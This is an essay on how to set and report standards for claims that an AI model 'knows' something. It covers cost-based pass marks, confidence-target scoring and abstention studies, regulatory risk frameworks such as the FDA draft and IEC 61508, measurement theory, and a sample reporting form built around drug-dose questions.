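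C is an average over the wrong answers the system gives, and a few severe errors can account for most of it. An answer of "4,000 mg" when the American bottle says 3,000 mg is still within the FDA's general limit. A tenfold error, like the unit conversion in the kidney study, could be far worse. Suppose 99 per cent of wrong answers do 10 units of harm and the other 1 per cent do 10,000. C is then about 110, and the pass mark is 99.1 per cent. Without the rare, severe errors, the pass mark would be 91 per cent. A test that counts every error equally can't distinguish a system that makes these severe errors from one that doesn't.

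The probability p also has to be specific to the answer in question. A model may be right 99.9 per cent of the time across all users but much less often about an unusual product. Anyone relying on the overall score would then place too much trust in the answers that most need checking.

The testers only estimate p, and by the 3/n rule they would need about 3,000 error-free tries to support a claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy.

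### Confidence targets

The same calculation explains a proposal for changing how benchmarks score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models make up answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed mainly used right-or-wrong scoring, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

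They propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Using that penalty as C, with B equal to 1, gives

C / (B + C) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)] = t

With this penalty, answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the probability of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 per cent and 9 for a target of 90 per cent. For 75 per cent, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

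Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. The new element is that the instructions would state the penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers would find it difficult to agree on the correct confidence threshold if the instructions left it out, but that stating one allows objective grading even if its value is arbitrary. If the threshold is unstated, the choice of penalty decides which model scores best, since a high penalty favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models. If it is stated, a single model could adapt and do best at every threshold.

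A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It replaced the penalty with a reward of t points for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed.

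With ordinary questions that did not mention scoring, this method reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the more careful version lower. But the scores with a one-point penalty imply that wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per cent of the total. For every 100 questions, the careful version gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, which must be true of nearly every serious use.

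When the instructions explained the scoring, the double-check improved all four models' scores at every penalty level. It helped even with no penalty, because the models then used their second try to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

### Whether models follow a stated target

The four models abstained more often as the target rose, but not often enough. Without the double-check, all of them scored below zero at targets of 75 and 90 per cent, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

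Models also have a confidence threshold for answering when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Google's Gemma 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6 per cent. By the formula for acting, that threshold suits a user for whom a wrong answer does about 0.63 times as much harm as a right one does good. The right threshold would be far higher in a hospital and zero in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. When the instructions did state a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

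Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models barely responded to the target percentage in the prompt. The main experiment used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75 per cent, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the target from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, though a higher target should have raised it. Without the line, the same change in target lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

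An abstention rate above 90 per cent leaves little room for a rise, so this comparison alone might understate how well models can respond. Moon also tested four other models that abstained on between 38 and 66 per cent of questions, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points. One version of the main models made inconsistent decisions on 40 per cent of the questions, declining a question at one target but answering it at a stricter one. A model with a fixed estimate of its chances of being correct should not do this.

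Not knowing how likely they are to be right does not seem to fully explain why the models fail to adjust to the target. Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, stated the target, and asked whether to give the answer. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Moon's results show that a model that refuses nine questions in ten may only be responding to the suggestion that it can abstain, rather than applying a strict standard. To tell which, testers have to change the target and see whether the refusals change with it.

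The alternative is to decide outside the model whether to release an answer. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a probability, and had software release the answer only if that probability exceeded the target. The models answered 46 per cent of questions at a target of 50 per cent, 17 per cent at 75, and 4 per cent at 90. This method guarantees that a stricter target never leads to more answers, but the probabilities may still be wrong, and badly so on a new kind of question.

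These models are much smaller than the leading ones. Kalai and colleagues found that the leading models do respond to a stated confidence threshold, though too weakly. They also concede that real users seldom state one. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly might still fail to recognize that a question about a toddler's medicine calls for more caution than one about a film.

### How regulated fields grade evidence

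Long before language models existed, regulators and engineers had to decide how much evidence is enough. Most of their schemes start with the intended use of a result.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies to computer models of medical devices. Its users first state the question they want to answer and the model's context of use. They then assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong (decision consequence). The checks have to be more rigorous when the risk is greater.

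The same model can need more evidence for one use than for another. For example, engineers can use a computer model to predict how much a blood pump will damage blood cells. The model needs less evidence if surgeons will use the pump for a few hours during a heart operation than if the pump will assist a failing heart for much longer, because a wrong prediction could do more harm during longer use.

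The FDA adapted this approach in a draft framework for AI models, which it published in January 2025. The framework covers models that companies use to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the risk, by combining model influence with decision consequence.
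4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks that vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also be dangerous, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is lower.

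If the model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, improve the model or narrow the context of use. The draft sets no general pass mark. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with it early, before they rely on the results. The draft was non-binding, and a company should check whether the FDA has since changed or replaced it. It does not cover a chatbot that tells patients how many pills to take, but the same two questions apply there: how much the answer determines what the patient does, and what happens if the answer is wrong.

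Industrial safety engineering sets numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level sets a range for the probability that a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, fails when needed. For functions that run continuously, the levels instead limit dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
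|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers set the level according to how much the system must reduce the risk. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the company will accept one overflow in 50,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3.

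The level applies to a particular safety function in a particular plant, so calling a general chatbot "level 3" would make no sense. The numbers also work best for parts that wear out at random. A software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and IEC 61508 deals with such faults mainly by requiring stricter design and testing methods at higher levels. A language model's errors can also recur this way. If a model has confused the American and Canadian bottles, it may give the wrong limit to everyone who asks in a certain way, even if its average accuracy is high.

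### What changes between settings

Moving a system from one setting to another can change the probability that it is right, the cost of an error, or both. Six differences matter most:

- **Inputs.** In Moon's study, software that used probabilities calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse than refusing everything when it met a different set, at a target of 75 per cent. Both sets consisted of short factual questions, so the change was much smaller than a move from a quiz to a hospital. Harder inputs also make a checker's approval weaker evidence.
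- **Tools.** Search and other tools can make answers better or worse, so testers need to measure accuracy again when the tools change.
- **Human checks.** If a pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong answers before they reach a patient, the expected cost of a wrong answer falls from 999 to about 100, and the pass mark from 99.9 to 99 per cent. The pharmacist's time has to come out of the gain, however, and the catch rate needs measuring.
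- **Number of uses.** At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a million answers include about 1,000 wrong ones. The pass mark stays the same if each error does the same harm as before. It rises if errors are worse together, as when thousands of people get the same wrong dose before anyone notices. Wider use also justifies more testing, because the cost of the test is spread over more answers.
- **Reversibility.** A programmer can undo a bad change to a website in minutes, but nobody can undo an overdose. A company can lower C by releasing a system to a few users first, or by adding a delay during which someone can cancel an action.
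- **Adversaries.** Ordinary users meet a model's mistakes by accident, whereas an attacker looks for them and repeats whatever works. Average accuracy then says little about the risk, and the relevant p is the probability that the system holds up against someone who is trying to make it fail.

A change in any of these can invalidate an earlier claim even if the model has stayed the same. If a hospital removes the pharmacist's check, the pass mark for the model rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the old test may no longer be good enough.

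### Who sets the standard

If the standard depends on the setting, a developer can choose a setting that suits the results. A company whose model is right 97 per cent of the time might describe the product as "for information only", apply the standard for a quiz, and announce that the model knows drug doses. Its customers may still use the product to decide how many pills to take. Contextualism seems especially open to this abuse, because under it the company's claim can be true in the company's own conversation.

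The usual remedy is to fix the threshold before the test, because someone who has seen a score of 97 per cent can easily find reasons why 95 is enough. Moon, for example, wrote down the main hypotheses and tests before the study's main run, logged later changes, and decided beforehand which results would count as a clear yes or a clear no. An outside timestamp shows only that the plan existed before grading, so the record relies partly on Moon's word.

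Even so, some conclusions depended on choices that another researcher might have made differently. One measure tested whether the models turned down more right answers than they would have by following their own estimates of how likely they were to be correct. The cut-off for a clear yes was 0.05, and the result was 0.068 (95 per cent interval 0.012 to 0.122). This was a clear yes under the rule based only on the estimate, but undecided under a stricter rule that required the whole interval to lie above the cut-off. Two of the seven main hypotheses also got different verdicts when a simple text-matching program graded the answers instead of a language model. Moon had fixed both rules before grading and reported both sets of verdicts, but a developer who had fixed neither could have reported whichever looked better. A threshold fixed in advance therefore protects readers only if the grader,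 the rule for uncertain results and the list of exclusions are also fixed in advance.

A developer that fixes a threshold early can still choose a low one. The value of C needs to come from someone who would bear the harm or answer for it, such as a hospital, a patients' group or a regulator. The FDA's draft moves in this direction by encouraging companies to discuss their risk assessments with the agency. Developers can help by reporting results at several thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues did. A hospital can then check the performance at 99.9 per cent, regardless of what the company considers good enough.

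A single accuracy standard for every use would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would be wrong for nearly every use. A 99.9 per cent standard would rule out useful quiz partners and drafting tools, while a 90 per cent standard would allow systems that give one patient in ten the wrong dose.

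## Whether comparison needs a single definition

A quiz company and a hospital can each have good reasons for using their own standard of knowledge. But if every tester uses a different standard, a buyer who reads that two models both "know" drug doses can't tell which one to choose. One remedy would be for everyone to adopt the same definition of "knows" and the same test for it.

### How a ranking can reverse

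Suppose testers ask two models about 100 facts and word each question in several ways. Under one definition, a model knows a fact if it answers the first wording correctly. Under the other, it has to answer every wording correctly. The scores in this table are invented:

| Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers one question | 90 | 80 |
| Answers every phrasing | 60 | 70 |

Model A leads by ten facts under the first definition, and model B leads by ten under the second. A gets 90 facts right at first but misses 30 of them, or a third, when the wording changes. B gets 80 right at first and then misses 10, or an eighth.

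Averaging the two scores doesn't settle the matter, since both models average 75. If a tester gives the first definition a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the combined scores are

A: 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

B: 80w + 70(1 − w) = 70 + 10w

A comes out ahead only if w is more than one half, so whoever chooses the weight also chooses the winner.

A ranking can reverse even when testers use the same questions and the same record of answers. Suppose two models each get five tries per question. Model C gets each question right half the time, while model D is always right on 60 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

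| Rule | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tries | 50% | 60% |
| At least one try correct | 97% | 60% |
| All five tries correct | 3% | 60% |

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that the rule for combining tries affects what they measure. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises choosing a rule that fits the purpose of the test and documenting it.

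### The case for one definition

Without a shared definition, developers can choose the test that makes their model look best. A's developer can publish the first row of the first table, B's developer can publish the second row, and each can advertise its model as the more knowledgeable one without saying anything false.

Trends are just as easy to distort. If A's developer reports the strict score one year and the lenient score the next, the model seems to improve from 60 to 90 without changing. Switching to a stricter test may hide real progress.

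*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on AI tests, draws a parallel with chemistry before the Karlsruhe Congress of 1860, when chemists used different atomic weights and so some wrote water as HO and others as H₂O. The parallel supports common reporting better than it supports a common definition of "knows". Chemists could settle their disagreement with evidence, which turned out to fit one set of weights better. But it is partly a choice whether a system counts as knowing something when it gives one right answer or only when it answers every phrasing of the question correctly.

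A single definition also wouldn't be enough to rank two models. If the 100 facts are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is 3 points for a score of 90 and 4 points for a score of 80. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is 5 points (√(3² + 4²)), and the 95 per cent interval for A's ten-point lead runs from about 0 to 20. The interval for B's lead under the strict definition runs from about −3 to 23, so B may not be ahead. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows these intervals, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

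NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says that common ways of reporting benchmarks may "conflate different notions of system performance", such as accuracy on the questions in the benchmark and accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent. NIST estimated the latter for 22 models on three benchmarks. Two testers could agree on what "knows" means and still report different results if one measures accuracy on the benchmark's questions and the other estimates accuracy on the wider pool.

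### The case against it

The lenient definition estimates how often a user would get the right answer from one ordinary question, and the strict one measures how stable the model's answers are. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge needs a third test, in which a correct answer to any one phrasing is enough to show that the model has the knowledge. Making one of these the official definition would leave the other two properties unmeasured. The specialists whom Fierro and colleagues surveyed didn't agree on a definition.

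A single pass mark has the further problem that trivia and medicine need different ones.

A fixed test also gives developers a reason to train their models towards it. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation. The law holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Keeping the questions secret is one precaution. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising answers, but it does less to stop a developer from training on questions of the same style, which could raise the score without helping users who ask in other ways.

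According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's August draft gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". That suits a hospital that wants to know whether a model works on its wards, but it makes results harder to compare between hospitals.

### Hardness and temperature

Metrology, the science of measurement, defines some quantities by the procedure used to measure them. The entry for *ordinal quantity* in the JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology gives Rockwell C hardness as its first example. A machine presses a diamond cone into metal with a small force, adds a larger force, and then removes the larger force. The hardness number depends on how much deeper the cone is than before the larger force was added. Metal that scores 60 is harder than metal that scores 30, but it isn't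 twice as hard, because differences and ratios between these numbers have no physical meaning.

Laboratories can compare hardness only if they closely follow the same procedure. The definition published by BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, requires the total force to be held for five seconds at 23 °C and specifies the cone's speed near the end. *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* explains that changing any one test parameter usually changes the result.

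The physicist Percy Bridgman thought all measurement was like this in principle. He had created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In a 1927 book, he argued that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept. By this reasoning, length measured with a ruler and distance to the moon measured by timing light are two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he let scientists keep one name for both if the two methods gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever they could use both. Even then, he considered the agreement only a practical reason for sharing the name.

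Temperature measurement shows how much work such agreement can take. Early instrument makers marked both mercury and alcohol thermometers 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, so the two kinds had to agree at those points. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his history of the subject how Victor Regnault tackled this problem in the 1840s by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that explained why some instruments were better than others, and people can now compare readings from thermometers that work in different ways.

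The OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines two measurement results as comparable if both trace back to the same reference through a documented chain of calibrations. They don't have to come from the same instrument. For example, the distances from Paris to London and from the earth to the moon are comparable because both trace back to the metre.

### Which kind "knows" is

Scores for what a model knows currently depend on how the test is run, as hardness numbers do. They change when testers alter the thinking time, the number of tries or the wording, and there is no common reference, like the metre for length, to correct for the difference.

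But the word "knows" means more than passing a test. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure fully defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is valid. If "knows" meant passing WikiProfile's four questions, then a model that passed them by guessing would know the facts. People do ask whether such a model was guessing, so they must mean something broader by "knows", just as "temperature" means more than the result of any one way of measuring it.

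Carl Hempel had a different objection to Bridgman: a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with endless concepts and no simple account of anything. The same would happen to AI testing if every prompt and number of tries defined its own kind of knowledge. In the 1950s, psychologists found a reasonable compromise by treating several operational definitions as revisable indicators of one concept.

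That compromise fits "knows" fairly well, although nobody has yet shown that the indicators agree. GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts in WikiProfile but did badly on BeQu. In *Inside-Out*, the gap between a probe and the model's outputs was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Switching tests can therefore help one model much more than another. "Knows" may also never become as unified as temperature, because some of the disagreement is about what users need, which better instruments won't resolve.

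JCGM's (2023) draft of the vocabulary's next edition has a new chapter on properties that sort things into classes without ranking them. Whether a model knows a particular fact is arguably such a property, and a score counts how many facts fall into the "known" class. A model that scores 80 out of 100 has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 40, but it doesn't necessarily know twice as much, because a different list of questions might have given scores of 60 and 50.

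### What agreement between tests would show

Equal totals are weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing. Suppose a model passes each test on 70 out of 100 facts. The results might match on only 40 facts, with 30 passing only the first test and another 30 only the second. If the tests were unrelated, their results would match on 58 facts on average (49 that pass both and 9 that fail both). Testers have to compare the results fact by fact to see whether the tests measure the same thing.

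Even close agreement between tests needs an explanation. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Two tests of knowledge could agree for a bad reason, such as both rewarding models that tend to guess. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend checking both that a test correlates with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and that it does not correlate with tests of something else (discriminant validity). For example, a tester could tell a model to guess less and run both tests again. The instruction doesn't change the stored facts, so if both scores fall sharply, the tests were partly measuring the model's tendency to answer.

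Salaudeen and colleagues also describe a way to compare models without agreeing on what the tests measure. A test can be valid for a purpose if it predicts the outcome that matters. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the general point in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A hospital could give ten models both the one-question test and the every-phrasing test, then have pharmacists count each model's errors on real questions from the wards. The better test for that hospital is the one whose ranking of the models comes closer to the ranking by errors. The pharmacists' time would be expensive, and the test that predicted errors better might not do so for models trained in a new way. Still, this comparison would settle the choice between A and B better than an argument about definitions would.

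### Fair conditions for different models

Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair if one of them handles that prompt badly. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a capability roughly as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

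In their example, a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so the model wasn't adding. A model that is adding should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording changes. Similarly, an answer about the dose limit should change for the Canadian bottle, but not when "daily limit" becomes "the most I can take in a day".

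Harding and Sharadin argue that no benchmark can define a capability, because most capabilities have no benchmark and every fixed set of questions differs somewhat from the conditions people care about. To compare two models fairly, they would search for the best prompt and settings for each model and exclude replies in which the model wasn't trying.

This is the right approach for finding out what a model could do, but it is a poor guide for a customer who will type one ordinary question. Leaving out replies can also inflate a cautious model's score. A model that tries only 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right scores 90 per cent. Harding and Sharadin accept that such a result deserves less trust.

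The International Network sensibly treats scoring and prompting separately. Evaluators should score answers the same way for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should adjust prompts on one part of the question set, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the rest for the final score. Otherwise, a prompt may work well only on the test questions. A fair comparison also needs similar effort for each model, or the ranking may only reflect which one the testers worked on longest.

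### One test with local pass marks

A more modest proposal is for everyone to run the same core test but set their own pass mark. The quiz company might accept a score of 80 and the hospital might require 99.9. Scores would be comparable, and the people who face the consequences of an error would decide how many errors to allow.

Changing the pass mark can't make up for using the wrong test, however. If the core test has one question about each fact, A scores 90 and B scores 80, so A passes at any mark that B does. A hospital whose staff phrase questions in many ways would prefer B, but couldn't learn this by raising the pass mark. The core test would have to include several wordings and repeated tries, and report each answer separately, so that every user could apply their own rule.

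Publishing each answer would give away the secret questions, but testers could publish the full record when they retire a set. To keep scores comparable over time, they could run the old and new sets on some of the same models and check that the results match, which is Bridgman's condition for keeping the same name for what the two sets measure.

### Several names instead of one

Instead of using "knows" by itself, testers could also say that a model has stored a fact, recalled it once, recalled it in every wording tested, or given it reliably in a particular product. Recalling a fact in every wording ranks above recalling it once, because a model that does the first has also done the second. Giving it reliably in a product can't be ranked above the others in the same way, because a model with a search tool can do that without ever having stored the fact.

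Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, can depend on which of several rival definitions people use. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that generative systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under three other kinds of definition, including one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under a definition based on replacing workers, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs.

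Aguilera Briones rates each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth across different subjects
- whether it states if the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies the standard or group of people for comparison
- whether the rule stays interpretable over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The rubric has no total score because a total would hide the disagreements the rubric is meant to show.

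Two of the criteria, breadth and acting alone, have little bearing on whether a model knows one fact. The others transfer well. "Answers every phrasing" would rate poorly on the first of these until somebody listed the phrasings, because a developer could choose easy ones. The audit is the most useful part, because a developer who writes the definition, runs the test and announces the result has three chances to favour its own model. Aguilera Briones has done all the scoring alone, and nobody has tested whether others would give the same ratings.

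### What standards bodies ask for

Guidance from standards bodies, much of it voluntary, covers how to test and report but does not impose a single definition of "knows". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with sections on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators estimate uncertainty and qualify their claims.

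In its guidance, the International Network says evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, and state what the definition leaves out. They should record the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the testing code, the prompts and the scoring rules. They should keep every input and output, along with the full record of any model used as a judge. The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires that evaluation results be shown to be reproducible and to hold outside the test.

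Some researchers also want reports to separate different kinds of performance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that measured 14 models on 12 reliability metrics. A reader who needs consistent answers could look at the consistency metrics and ignore an overall score.

Reporting how each result was measured doesn't make incompatible results comparable. If readers learn that model A scored 90 when asked one question per fact and model B scored 70 when asked every phrasing, they can avoid ranking the two scores together, but they can't tell which model did better. To compare the models, they need the individual answers, so they can score both by the same rule. Each comparison therefore needs a shared procedure, but the procedure can vary with what people want to find out.

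### A reporting form

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A form that puts the claim and the test side by side makes those questions easier to answer. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* adds a useful rule that an empty field in such a form should be treated as a claim the evaluator did not make.

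The form below covers the nine parts of a claim and adds rows for who did the testing and what the claim leaves out. All the details except the label limit are invented.

| Part | Knowledge claim | Verification claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in full | Model B gave the US label limit for Extra Strength Tylenol correctly in all 300 wordings tested | The dose table in this leaflet matches the US labels of all 12 products it lists |
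| System and version | Model B, version 2.1, tested 10–12 September 2026 | Model B, version 2.1, wrote the leaflet on 14 September 2026 |
| Content | The limit for adults is 3,000 mg in 24 hours | The 12 daily limits in the table |
| Elicitation | One try at each of 300 wordings, drawn at random from questions to pharmacists; thinking on, search off | Third draft; the checker rejected the first two |
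| Criterion | "3,000 mg" or "six 500 mg pills"; refusals count as wrong | The number, the unit and the time period all match |
| Pass mark | Error rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence; the hospital fixed this on 1 September | All 12 limits match |
| Evidence | 300 correct out of 300; upper bound on the error rate 0.99 per cent; every answer published | 12 matches out of 12; all three drafts and the checker's record published |
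| Context of use | A hospital enquiry desk where a pharmacist checks each answer | Adults at home who have bought one of the products |
| Specification | Not needed | The manufacturers' US labels on 14 September 2026 |
| Checker | Not needed | A program that compares the table with the labels; it passed 2 of 200 planted errors |
| Tester and interests | Hospital staff, with no payment from the developer | The leaflet's publisher, which wants to print it soon |
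| Not covered | Other products, children, people with liver disease, later versions of the model | The rest of the leaflet, people with liver disease, later changes to the labels |

The 300 wordings matter more than the 300 correct answers, because ten wordings tried 30 times each could also give 300 out of 300 but would be a sample of only ten. For the leaflet, the form lists the two rejected drafts because a pass after repeated attempts is weaker evidence.

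Suppose the developer of model A announces that its model was also right 300 times out of 300, using a single wording. The scores are identical, but a hospital that compared the two elicitation rows would see that only B's result is much help in predicting how the model will answer its staff's questions. The hospital could then test model A on the same 300 wordings used for model B.
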